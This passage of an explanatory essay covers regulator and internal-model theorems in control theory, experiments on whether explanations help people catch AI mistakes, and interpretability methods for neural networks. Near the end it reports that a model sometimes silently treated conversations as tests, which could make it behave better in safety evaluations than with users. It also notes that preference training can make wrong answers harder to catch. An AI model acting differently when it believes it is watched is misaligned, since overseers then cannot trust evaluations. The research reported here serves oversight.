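the remainder when we divide the sum of state $s$ and action $r$ by 3. A regulator that always chooses 0 leaves the three outcomes equally likely, at 1.58 bits. One that chooses 0, 2 and 1 in states 0, 1 and 2 gets outcome 0 every time, so the entropy is zero. If it tossed a coin between 2 and 0 in state 1, the outcome would be 1 in a sixth of all cases and the entropy would rise to 0.65 bits. The best regulator has to track the state, and someone who saw only its actions could work out what state the system had been in.

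Now let the outcome be $z = r$, whatever the state. A regulator that always chooses 0 is optimal. Its action is still a mathematical function of the state, because each state has exactly one action. By Conant and Ashby's definition, the regulator is therefore a model of the system, although its actions contain no information about the system.

### Why the title claims more than the proof

Conant and Ashby concluded that making a model of the system, previously considered optional, is compulsory. In their comments on the proof, however, they accept that a regulator can be optimal without being a model, and say only that such a regulator is unnecessarily complex. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the theorem applies to only some good regulators, as John Baez and John Wentworth had already pointed out in blog posts.

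Wentworth mainly objects to the word "model". Building a model usually means using partial information to work out something you can't see. The proof assumes that the regulator responds directly to the state, so there is nothing to work out, and in the first example a list of three actions is enough. Conant and Ashby themselves admitted that "isomorphism", their term for the likeness between a model and its object, has so many definitions that one could make almost any claim true by choosing among them.

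A regulator can also keep the entropy of outcomes low and still fail. If a heating system always kept a house at 60°C, the temperature would have zero entropy. Conant and Ashby first described regulation as keeping events within a set of good ones, but they then measured it by entropy, which doesn't depend on whether the outcomes are good.

In Wentworth's repair, the regulator receives some information about the system and stores part of it before a second message determines which task it faces. Suppose that it stores as little as it can while still performing every task as well as possible. Suppose also that whenever two pieces of evidence support different conclusions about the system, at least one task has a different best action for each. Then what the regulator stores must be equivalent to the probabilities of the system's possible states given the evidence, which is a model in the ordinary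 sense.

A controller with one fixed task can rely on a rule, but one that may face many different tasks needs to know the state of the system. For example, an operator might look once at a tank that is low, half full or high, and have to act later without looking again. If she will only have to decide whether to drain it, she just needs to remember whether it was high. If she may have to drain it or fill it, she must remember which of the three levels she saw. Operators of automated plants need to know the system's state because designers leave them the tasks that nobody could specify in advance.

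### How a thermostat does without

A thermostat measures only the temperature it controls, not the weather, the draughts or the number of people in the room. Suppose it turns a heater on at 19.5°C and off at 20.5°C. The heater can warm the room by 4°C an hour, and the room loses a tenth of the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures every hour.

If it is 5°C outside, a room at 20°C loses about 1.5°C an hour, and the heater needs to run for about 38% of the time. At −10°C outside, the room loses 3°C an hour, and the heater needs to run for 75% of the time. The thermostat produces the right proportion without calculating it, by switching the heater on whenever the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. It fails only below about −20°C, when the heater can't keep up even if it runs continuously.

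Engineers call this feedback, because the result of an action determines the next action. Conant and Ashby thought it a "primitive and demonstrably inferior" method, because an error has to occur before the regulator can correct it. They give the example of a cow, which keeps its blood warm in two ways. When the blood cools, a centre in the brain makes the body produce more heat. But if icy air blows past the animal, nerves in the skin sense the cold first, and the body produces heat before the blood has cooled. They argue that only the second kind of regulation, which responds to the cause of the error, can in principle be perfect.

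The comparison is fair if the aim is to remove all variation, but a householder is content with a room that stays within half a degree of 20°C. A heating system that responded to the causes of temperature changes would need to measure the outside temperature, the sunshine and the people in the room, and have accurate figures for how much each affects the room's temperature. If somebody left a window open, the system would keep supplying only as much heat as the room needs with the window closed.

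### The internal model principle

Some controllers that use feedback do eventually remove an error completely. Bruce Francis and W. M. Wonham showed in the 1970s what this requires in linear systems, where effects add up in proportion to their causes. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, gives a version for much simpler mathematical objects, plain sets and functions. A controller must contain a model of whatever generates the signals it has to follow or cancel, provided that four conditions hold:

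- Whatever state everything starts in, it settles into a pattern set by the outside world.
- Once it has settled, the error is exactly zero.
- The controller receives information from outside only through the error, so while the error is zero it runs on its own.
- The controller's behaviour in that period is enough to distinguish the different states of the outside world.

While the error is zero, the controller receives no new information from outside, but it must keep cancelling a disturbance that may still be changing. Something inside the controller must therefore change in the same way as the disturbance. Wonham also shows that the controller must have both error feedback and an internal model if the error is to stay at zero even when the system's properties vary.

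The heated room shows how small this model can be. Replace the on/off thermostat with a controller that supplies heat in proportion to the error $e$, the number of degrees by which the room is too cold. It warms the room by $Ke$ degrees an hour. With a target of 20°C and an outside temperature of 5°C, the room settles when the heat gained equals the heat lost:

$$Ke = \frac{15 - e}{10}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e = \frac{1.5}{K + 0.1}.$$

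The room stays 1.36°C too cold if $K = 1$ and 0.15°C too cold if $K = 10$. A stronger reaction shrinks the error but never removes it, because with no error there would be no heat.

The controller can also keep a running total that grows while the room is too cold and shrinks while it is too warm, and add that total to the heat it supplies. The room can settle only when the error is zero, since otherwise the total would still be changing. By then the total has reached 1.5°C an hour, matching the heat the room loses. Engineers call this part of the controller an integrator. It models a constant disturbance, because its output stays constant when the error is zero, but it contains no description of walls, windows or weather. If the outside temperature rose and fell in a regular daily wave, the controller would need an internal oscillation with the same period to cancel the effect completely.

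Conant and Ashby's point about feedback still holds here. If the weather suddenly turns colder, the room cools before the total catches up. The internal model removes the lasting error but does not prevent this initial drop in temperature.

The four conditions exclude many controllers that work well. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) object that a controller that must stay within a margin despite random noise can never stop reacting, so it never runs on its own. They also find it hard to justify the standard proof's assumption that, once everything has settled, each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system. Without that assumption, they can show only that the controller models the environment, the controlled system and itself taken together.

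### Models that an observer can find in any regulator

Virgo and colleagues take a different approach and ask when an observer can treat a regulator *as if* it had beliefs. They start from a set $G$ of good combined states of the regulator and its environment. The regulator is good if $G$ contains a non-empty set $R$ that the pair never leaves once they are in it. When the regulator is in state $x$, the observer attributes to it the belief that the environment is in one of the states

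$$\psi(x) = \{\,y : (x, y) \in R\,\}.$$

These beliefs provably change consistently as new readings arrive, meaning they never rule out a possibility that the earlier beliefs and the new reading leave open.

For example, a thermostat that reads whole degrees might turn on at 19 and off at 21, in a room that warms or cools by one degree at each step. The thermostat and room then cycle through four combined states: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20. An observer can therefore say that the thermostat "believes" the room is at 19 or 20 degrees when it is on, and at 20 or 21 when it is off.

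The theorem covers every good regulator, including a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so the belief an observer attributes to it never changes. A detective ruling out suspects one by one is at the other extreme, because her beliefs depend closely on what she has found. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's practical conclusion that designers must begin by building a model. Their theorem is more general than the earlier ones, but an engineer can't use it to work out how much a controller has to contain, because a controller can satisfy it while containing nothing of interest.

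Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, tries to measure how much. He compares a record of the outcome with the regulator on and with it off. The complexity of a record is the length of the shortest program that would print it, so a steady temperature has a simpler record than a wandering one. Let $\Delta$ be the number of bits by which the regulator simplifies the record, and let $M$ be the number of bits that the world $W$ and the regulator $R$ have in common, meaning the saving from describing them together instead of separately. Ruffini proves that, for some constant $C$,

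$$P(W, R \mid \text{record}) \le C\,2^{M-\Delta}.$$

The probability on the left is based on the prior assumption that shorter programs are more likely. Each bit by which $M$ falls short of $\Delta$ halves the upper limit, so a shortfall of 20 bits reduces it by a factor of about a million. Ruffini concludes that a regulator that greatly simplifies the outcome very probably carries information about the world.

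This is hard to reconcile with ordinary thermostats. $M$ can't be much larger than the length of the regulator's program. If a 200-bit program removes 10,000 bits of variation from a year's temperatures, the limit on its probability is tiny, yet simple devices do this every winter. The limit is so low because the probability depends on the record made with the regulator on, and someone who saw only a steady temperature would have little reason to suspect complicated weather. Ruffini describes the on/off thermostat's model as very compressed, little more than the facts that heating warms the room, that the room responds slowly and that conditions change gradually. That description seems fair, but such a model is far from an understanding of the house.

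### When feedback is enough

To keep an outcome within bounds by feedback, a controller must be able to measure the outcome, and at least the direction of its action's effect must be known. It must also act faster than the error grows and have enough range to overcome the largest disturbance. If a thermostat is wired backwards, the heater runs when the room is too hot, and good measurements only make matters worse. The stall warning on Air France 447 misled the co-pilot in a similar way, by stopping when he made the wrong move.

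The person who benefits from an action doesn't have to be the one who knows its effect. Ashby pointed out that a perfect regulator gives complete control of the outcome to whoever sets its target, even if that person knows nothing about the disturbances. A householder only has to turn a dial because the designer has already dealt with the disturbances. So a theorem about what a regulator must contain doesn't establish what its users must know, though somebody has to notice if the four requirements stop holding.

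Delay is one reason a simple thermostat can fail to keep a room's temperature steady. Suppose that heat reaches the room two hours after the thermostat switches the heating on, and keeps arriving for two hours after it switches the heating off. With an outside temperature of 5°C, the room will swing between about 17 and 25°C. A more sensitive thermometer won't help, because the current temperature doesn't reflect the heat already on its way. The controller needs to predict what that heat will do, which requires a model of the delay and of the room. The engineer Otto Smith built such a model into his method of predictive control.

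People can sometimes control a system they cannot explain if they discover its errors quickly and can act on them. A hospital can keep a diagnostic neural network's error rate within bounds without understanding the network, if biopsies soon show which diagnoses were wrong and doctors can adjust its threshold or stop using it. If the errors take five years to discover, thousands of patients may receive wrong diagnoses before anyone corrects the first one.

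Feedback is also useless against irreversible harm, because it acts only after an error has occurred. A boiler operator cannot undo a burst, so he has to act on its causes, as the cow's skin does. To do that, he needs to know beforehand which causes matter and how large a margin to leave.

Finally, feedback can control only what somebody measures. Wonham quotes Mark Twain, whose teacher on the Mississippi told him to steer by the shape of the river in his head and ignore the one before his eyes. A pilot needs that remembered shape when he can't trust what he sees. The operators at Three Mile Island could see the water level only in the pressuriser. To work out how much water was in the core, they would have had to combine that level with the pressure and temperature, using a model of how water behaves as it starts to boil.

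## Do explanations help people catch a system's mistakes?

Explanations often fail to help people catch a system's mistakes, and some make people worse at it. An explanation can make people feel they understand a system, help them predict what it will do, or help them notice when it is wrong. People often confuse these effects, but experiments have found the first two without the third. Explanations seem most useful when they give people a quick way to check an answer against something other than the system.

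### The feeling of understanding

In experiments published in 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people overrate their understanding of things like bicycles. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. People learned a 7-point scale from shallow to deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their ratings were lower. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) says that people who try to explain a cylinder lock or a flush toilet may come up with only one or two correct parts.

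Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. The illusion was much weaker for facts, such as the names of capital cities, and for film plots, and it was absent for procedures such as cooking pasta.

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, suspected that people had misread the first question, since someone who rates her understanding of a zipper may be thinking about how to use one. They repeated the procedure with 83 students and told some of them to rate only how well they understood the physical workings. These students' ratings of a zipper fell much less after they tried to explain it, and their ratings of an air pump did not fall significantly. So much of the illusion seems to come from confusing the ability to use a thing with the ability to explain it. Everyday language encourages this confusion. *Subjective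 Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that a person who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not to hear about radio waves.

An employer who asks operators whether they understand a machine may learn only whether they feel able to run it. The employer learns more by asking them to explain it, which may also make them more cautious in general. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers (2023) reports that people who tried to explain a zipper then rated their understanding of snow lower.

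Reading somebody else's explanation may give people a false sense of understanding. Keil mentions research in which people felt a rush of insight although their understanding had not improved. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* argues that such illusions will grow as search engines and AI make answers easier to get, but reports no experiment testing this.

### Guessing the price of an apartment

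*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can see how a model works are better at predicting its outputs and correcting its mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a simple statistical model. The model multiplied each feature of an apartment by a fixed number and added up the results. For example, each bathroom added $350,000 to the estimate and each square foot added $1,000.

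Some people had a model that used only two features of an apartment, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Others had a model that used eight, including the number of bedrooms, the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Within each group, some people saw the model's formula and others saw only its prediction. Everyone saw all eight features of every apartment, and the two models gave the same rounded prediction for nearly every apartment, so differences in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

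In the first experiment, people practised on ten apartments and learned what each had sold for. Then they saw twelve more. For each one they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. If $m$ is the model's prediction, $u_m$ a person's guess at it and $u_a$ her own estimate, then

$$|m-u_m| \qquad\text{and}\qquad |m-u_a|$$

measure how badly she predicts the model and how far she departs from it. Departing from it is usually a mistake on ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than people were. It is the right thing to do when the model is badly wrong.

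The researchers invented the last apartment to make the model fail. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model did not account for how many bathrooms a one-bedroom apartment needs, so the two extra bathrooms raised its prediction by $700,000.

People who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output. They reported slightly more confidence in the model than people with the hidden eight-feature model, but they followed it no more closely on ordinary apartments. On the invented apartment, people who saw either formula stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who saw none. On another test apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw a formula also made worse estimates than those who didn't, and people who had no model did best.

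The later experiments looked for the cause:

| Experiment | People | What was new | Did seeing the formula make people worse at correcting the largest errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, to resemble the rest of the country | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates before they met the model | No |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people saw a warning that the layout was unusual | Yes without the warning, no clear difference with it |

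### Too much information, or attention in the wrong place?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the most likely cause is information overload. A person studying a formula pays less attention to the apartment, so she may not notice that it has three bathrooms and one bedroom. The third and fourth experiments fit this explanation, because people who first make their own estimate have to look at the apartment, and a warning points them to the odd feature. In the first two experiments, people who saw the eight-feature formula, which was the most to read, were the worst at predicting the model's estimates and at estimating ordinary prices.

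The researchers also considered anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number a person has just seen or given. People who knew the formula could accurately guess the model's inflated prediction, and that high guess may have raised their own estimates. People without the formula often assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed lower. But seeing the formula still did harm in the fourth experiment, where nobody had to guess the model's prediction, so anchoring on that guess can't be the whole explanation.

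Overload doesn't fully explain the fourth experiment either. Everyone in it had the two-feature model, whose formula is short enough to memorise. A warning would also help people notice the layout whatever had made them miss it. The formula may have drawn their attention to the two quantities in it, bathrooms and floor area, and away from the number of bedrooms. Similarly, an operator whose display explains a decision in terms of the sensors the computer used could miss a sign of trouble on a sensor it ignored.

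The visible formula did help the researchers themselves find errors. They saw that it gave a lot of weight to bathrooms regardless of an apartment's other features, and used this to design apartments on which it would fail. They had plenty of time and were looking for a weakness, whereas the participants in the experiments were trying to estimate a price.

### Explanations that persuade

People may take an explanation as a reason to agree with a system. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave people tasks from three datasets and help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People and the AI together did better than either did alone, but explanations did not improve the results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

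Earlier studies had found that explanations improved people's decisions, but only when the AI was more accurate than both the people and the best team. Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen even if explanations do nothing except persuade. Suppose that the AI is right with probability $p$, that a person working alone is right with probability $q$, and that she accepts a share $a$ of the AI's answers without being able to tell good ones from bad. If her own accuracy doesn't depend on whether the AI is right, the share of correct decisions is

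$$ap+(1-a)q.$$

Suppose she is right 90% of the time when she agrees with the system ($p=0.9$) and 70% of the time when she disagrees ($q=0.7$). An explanation that raises how often she agrees ($a$) from 60% to 80% then raises her accuracy from 82% to 86%. If $p$ and $q$ are both 0.8, her accuracy stays at 80% however often she agrees.

In the first case, explanations improve the average result but make the person worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Of every 1,000 answers, the AI gets 100 wrong, and the person accepts 80 of these with explanations, compared with 60 without them. Researchers have to count acceptances of right and wrong answers separately to find out whether explanations help people catch errors.

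### When do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone (Hedges' *g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

This scale lets researchers compare experiments that measure performance in different units, such as diagnoses and essay marks. It divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores:

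$$g = J\,\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{together}}-\bar{x}_{\text{best alone}}}{s}.$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation, and $J$ is a correction factor slightly below 1 that matters mainly in small experiments. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means the combination scores 2.3 points lower. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

The average includes gains from combining people and AI on tasks where the people were better, and losses on tasks where the AI was better. One likely reason is that people who do a task well can also recognise a bad answer to it, whereas a weaker person who overrules a stronger AI will often replace a right answer with a wrong one. This is worrying for oversight because people tend to use machines for tasks where the machines outperform them.

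In the same experiments, people with AI still did considerably better than people alone, by 0.64, though they fell short of whichever was better on its own, the people or the AI. A hospital also can't always know in advance whether its doctors or its software will do better with a new group of patients.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to search for and analyse experiments with generative AI, which includes language models, and found much the same pattern in 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse by 0.35 than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

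This time explanations did seem to help, as the gain over people working alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave explanations. However, those experiments may also have differed from the others in their tasks or participants. The comparison also covers overall performance rather than how often people caught errors. The gain was largest when the AI outperformed people working alone, and in that case an explanation can raise performance just by persuading people to agree with the AI.

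### Can people judge a language model's answer?

A language model can write a justification for almost any answer, including a wrong one. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested whether these justifications help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They used answers to 40 competition-style mathematics problems, and half the answers were wrong. Each of 19 students judged eight answers without a justification and eight with one. The students were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% of the time with them. That is a difference of about four correct judgements out of 152 of each kind, so the experiment shows no clear benefit or harm.

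The justifications did help judges who hadn't worked on the problem. When three language models had to judge the answers immediately, they were right 55% of the time, little better than chance. Justifications raised this to 85%. But the models did equally well without justifications if they could reason first. The students had probably already done this reasoning, so the justifications added little.

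Zhu and colleagues then used AI judges to test justifications on a larger scale. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge who accepts everything is also right 90% of the time. The researchers therefore sorted the answers into four groups, based on whether the answer was right and whether a judge had assessed it correctly without the justification, and gave each group equal weight. With this weighting, a judge who accepts everything scores 50%.

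On this measure, more accurate models tended to score lower, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to spot. Training that adjusts a model towards responses people prefer may be part of the cause. For one small model, judges who saw justifications caught 72% of a difficult group of wrong answers before this training and 60% after it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training makes wrong answers sound as fluent as right ones, which removes clues to the error.

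Rewriting the justifications in a different style didn't help the judges, and neither did wording that expressed how confident the model was. Two methods that gave the judges information missing from the original justifications did help. For mathematics, the model compared its solution with others it had produced for the same problem, and the new justification pointed out any conflicts. For factual questions, the new justification included the results of an outside fact-check. The judges were language models, so people might benefit less.

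Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) found in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* that teaching people a language model's patterns of failure helped them anticipate when it was likely to be wrong, but didn't make the people and the model more accurate together. For example, someone may know that a model is bad at a certain kind of arithmetic and still be unable to do the sum herself.

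### Making an answer cheap to check

These results make more sense if we ask how much work an explanation saves the person checking the answer. Suppose an AI says 8,051 is not prime. If it explains that it applied a reliable test, the reader has to trust the AI or run the test again, but if it says that 8,051 is 83 times 97, the reader can check the answer in less than a minute.

The second explanation is useful even if the AI found the answer in some other way. Zhu and colleagues cite research showing that a language model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to predict the model but matters much less to someone who can check the answer directly. Zhu and colleagues also cite Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who argue that explanations rarely improve the decisions people make with AI because they rarely let people verify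 the answer.

Checking also has to be worth the time. Let $e$ be the chance that an answer is wrong, $L$ the loss from accepting a wrong answer and $c$ the cost of a check that would reveal the error. It makes sense to check if

$$eL > c.$$

If 5% of answers are wrong and each mistake takes an hour to fix, it is worth spending up to three minutes checking each answer. A reader could look up a quoted sentence in that time, but not redo an analysis. If the system improves until only 0.5% of its answers are wrong, a check is worth at most 18 seconds. More accurate systems therefore need explanations that are quicker to check, or people will reasonably stop checking. When a mistake can kill someone, the loss is so large that even slow checks are worthwhile.

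Rereading a system's answer takes little effort but is a weak way to catch mistakes. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes 77 people who did three tasks with a language model into which researchers had planted plausible misinformation. Those who relied on it too heavily kept returning to its responses as they worked. Rereading a false statement doesn't reveal that it is false, so they needed another source or their own estimate to compare it with.

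Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest asking people for their own answer before they see the system's, showing its workings only on request, and warning people about unusual cases. Making one's own estimate takes much of the time the system was supposed to save, and a warning works only if somebody knows which cases to warn about. The researchers could find such cases by reading a formula with two or eight numbers in it, but nobody can read the retinal network's 22 million parameters that way.

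## Can researchers work out how a system works after it has been built?

Researchers can often work out part of how a finished system works, but rarely all of it. They have fully explained a few very small neural networks. In large language models, they can find internal quantities that stand for recognisable ideas, and can sometimes change a model's behaviour by adjusting them. They can't yet show that they have found everything that matters.

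### A circuit that nobody designed

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996), Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex describes how he had a computer design a circuit by trial and error. The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000, using 100 cells in one corner of a chip that software can rewire. The computer began with 50 random designs, tested each on the real chip with ten half-second bursts of sound, and bred new designs from the best. After about 4,100 generations, the output switched cleanly between five volts for one tone and zero for the other.

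The chip had no clock to time the tones. Each cell reacted in less than 5 billionths of a second, and one cycle of the lower tone lasted at least 200,000 times as long.

Thompson tested which cells mattered by fixing them one after another at a constant value and keeping each change that did no harm. Only 32 cells were necessary. Several of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet fixing one of them made the circuit work much worse. Thompson suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic effects. The circuit worked over the 10°C range in which it had evolved, but became unreliable when he warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening.

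Later analysis explained much of this. The circuit responds to the length of each pulse in the incoming tone. All the cells settle into fixed states within 20 billionths of a second of a pulse's start and stay in them until the pulse ends. The output is correct almost immediately afterwards, so something on the chip must register the length of the pulse while no cell is switching. It may be an electric charge that slowly builds up or leaks away, but nobody has confirmed this. Neither a simulation nor a copy made from separate chips reproduced the effect. The unconnected cells lie on or beside wires where timing is critical, and they slightly change the delays.

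Although the central mechanism remained unknown, the analysis showed that the circuit is very unlikely to go wrong after a long period of normal operation, because every pulse returns all the cells to the same fixed states.

### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

People designed the microprocessor in the Apple I and Commodore 64 and understand it completely. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used it to test neuroscientists' methods for studying brains. They used a simulation of all 3,510 transistors, and could record or disable any of them while the chip started up three video games.

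| Method | What it found | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling each transistor in turn | All three games needed 1,560 transistors, and none needed another 1,565. Some transistors mattered to only one game. | A "Donkey Kong transistor" does a simple job, such as part of an addition, that has nothing specific to do with Donkey Kong. |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors showed a strong relationship. | None of those examined was directly involved in setting the brightness. |
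| Using one region's past activity to predict another's | The chip's small number stores affect the part that holds the results of arithmetic, which is true. | In one game it missed the influence in the other direction. It also linked two parts that work independently. |
| Summarising all the activity as six patterns | Some patterns matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. | How the chip uses these signals to compute anything. |

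None of the methods produced the description engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, sends numbers to an adder and stores the result. Jonas and Kording already had all the data, so collecting more wouldn't have helped.

The researchers partly blame their choice of tasks, because running a video game uses many of the chip's functions at once. If the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation, disabling transistors would have revealed more. Someone who already suspected that the chip contained an adder would know to try this. The study is therefore better evidence against applying standard methods without a hypothesis than against the methods themselves.

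Researchers who study neural networks have the same complete access, and they can give a network any input they choose. But nobody divided the network into modules with separate jobs, so it may not have any.

### Finding and testing features

*Interpretability* researchers try to work out what a trained network computes. They usually start with *features*, quantities inside the network that stand for something, such as whether a text is in French. Features are hard to find because, as Alvarado and Humphreys pointed out, a network may mix many of them across the same units.

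Researchers who already know what they are looking for can train a *probe*, a simple program that tries to read a property from the network's internal values. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Jonas and Kording ran into the same problem with pixel brightness.

A *sparse autoencoder* looks for features without a list of what to find. Let $x$ be the list of values in one layer of the network. The autoencoder learns a large number of directions $d_i$ and describes $x$ as a mixture of them, in amounts $f_i$ that can't be negative:

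$$x \approx \sum_i f_i\,d_i.$$

It learns by making the following quantity small over many inputs:

$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_i f_i\,d_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i.$$

The first term penalises a poor copy of $x$. The second penalises using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. In the made-up network whose two units hold $o + c$ and $o - c$, the autoencoder should find the direction $(1, 1)$ for the shape of the optic disc and $(1, -1)$ for colour, if most photographs show only one of them strongly.

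Researchers then have to work out what each direction means. They can give a language model the passages in which a feature is most active and have it write a description, such as "computer code that opens files". A second model uses only this description to predict where the feature will be active in new text, and researchers measure how well the predictions match the feature's actual activity.

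Even a good description of a feature doesn't show that it affects the output, so researchers change the feature and check whether the output changes. They can set it to zero, replace it with its value from another input, or *steer* the network by adding to it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) illustrates steering with a medical chatbot that drops its correct advice as soon as a patient disagrees. Researchers give the model matched pairs of statements, one standing firm and one giving in, and average the differences between the internal values the two produce. They then add a multiple of this average to the model's internal values while it writes its answer, which should make it less likely to give in.

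### A network that adds on a circle

Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, recovered the whole algorithm of a small network that added numbers from 0 to 112 as if on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which is 13 more than 113, so the answer is 13. The network was trained on about 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, without being given the rule. At first it memorised those answers and failed on the rest. After much more training, it began to get the others right too. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

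They found that the network turns each number into angles. For a whole number $k$, the number $a$ becomes the angle $2\pi k a/113$. The network represents this by its sine and cosine, and adds two angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$ with identities from school trigonometry, such as

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta.$$

It then gives every possible answer $c$ a score, roughly

$$\sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right),$$

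and chooses the highest. The correct answer turns every angle into a whole number of circles, so each cosine is 1. With $k = 1$ alone, the wrong answer 14 would score 0.998 for 55 + 71, almost as high as the right one. The network used five values of $k$: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, 13 scores 5 and 14 scores about −2.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the computation. They measured how well the network did with only the five key frequencies, and how well it did without them. Both measures changed steadily before the network's accuracy on new sums suddenly rose, so someone who knew the algorithm could have watched it form. But the researchers had to analyse a finished network before they knew what to measure.

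An explanation of one network may not fit another that does the same task. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), Zhong and colleagues found that networks learn this kind of addition in one of two ways, which they called "Clock" and "Pizza". In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to related operations, such as combining rotations and reflections of a shape. Barez and colleagues recount that other researchers later found this explanation incomplete and proposed another, and that in 2025 a third team found both incomplete. These networks were tiny, and the researchers knew exactly what task each performed.

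### Tracing a language model's steps

Large language models perform too many tasks for anyone to recover a single algorithm, so Anthropic tried to explain one answer at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The researchers train a substitute for parts of the model, built from features that are easier to interpret. For a given prompt, they then graph which features were active, how strongly each contributed to later ones, and which led to the next word.

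A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". To test this, they replaced the Texas features with those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". So the model was working through an intermediate step and hadn't simply memorised the answer.

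The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, the graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The researchers chose the prompts themselves, so the share could differ in everyday use.

A graph of the substitute may not describe the original model. Two programs can give the same output by different methods, so a feature in the substitute may have no counterpart in the original. The California test addresses this problem because the researchers made the change in the original model. The result is evidence that the original uses the step through Texas, but the test can't reveal a second route to the answer that the substitute left out.

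In May 2025 Anthropic released its tools for use on models whose parameters are public. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from five organisations including Google DeepMind, then replicated and extended the work.

### What researchers can read in late 2026

Researchers can now get plain-English descriptions of a model's internal state. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of a language model. One learns to turn a list of internal values into a written description, and the other learns to turn the description back into the values. The closer the reconstructed values are to the originals, the more information the description must have preserved.

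The researchers used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions indicated that the model sometimes treated a conversation as a test without saying so in its answers. Such a model may behave better in safety tests than it does with real users. The training does not reward descriptions for being true, so the researchers checked the findings by other methods.

Another technique, the *Jacobian lens*, reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. A Jacobian is a table showing how much a slight change in each internal value would change each output. The lens averages these tables over many positions in a text, which gives researchers a fixed way to translate internal values into words. *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI* (Bergmann, 2026) dates the lens's publication to July 2026. By October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey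 (*Circuits Updates*, 2026) had improved the lens to show the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably. They released the code and a demonstration on an open model.

These methods require access to a model's internal values, so outsiders can use them only on open models unless a company gives them access. The methods can also require a lot of computation. Barez and colleagues note that training the substitute used in circuit tracing can take thousands of processor-hours for a model with 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models have.

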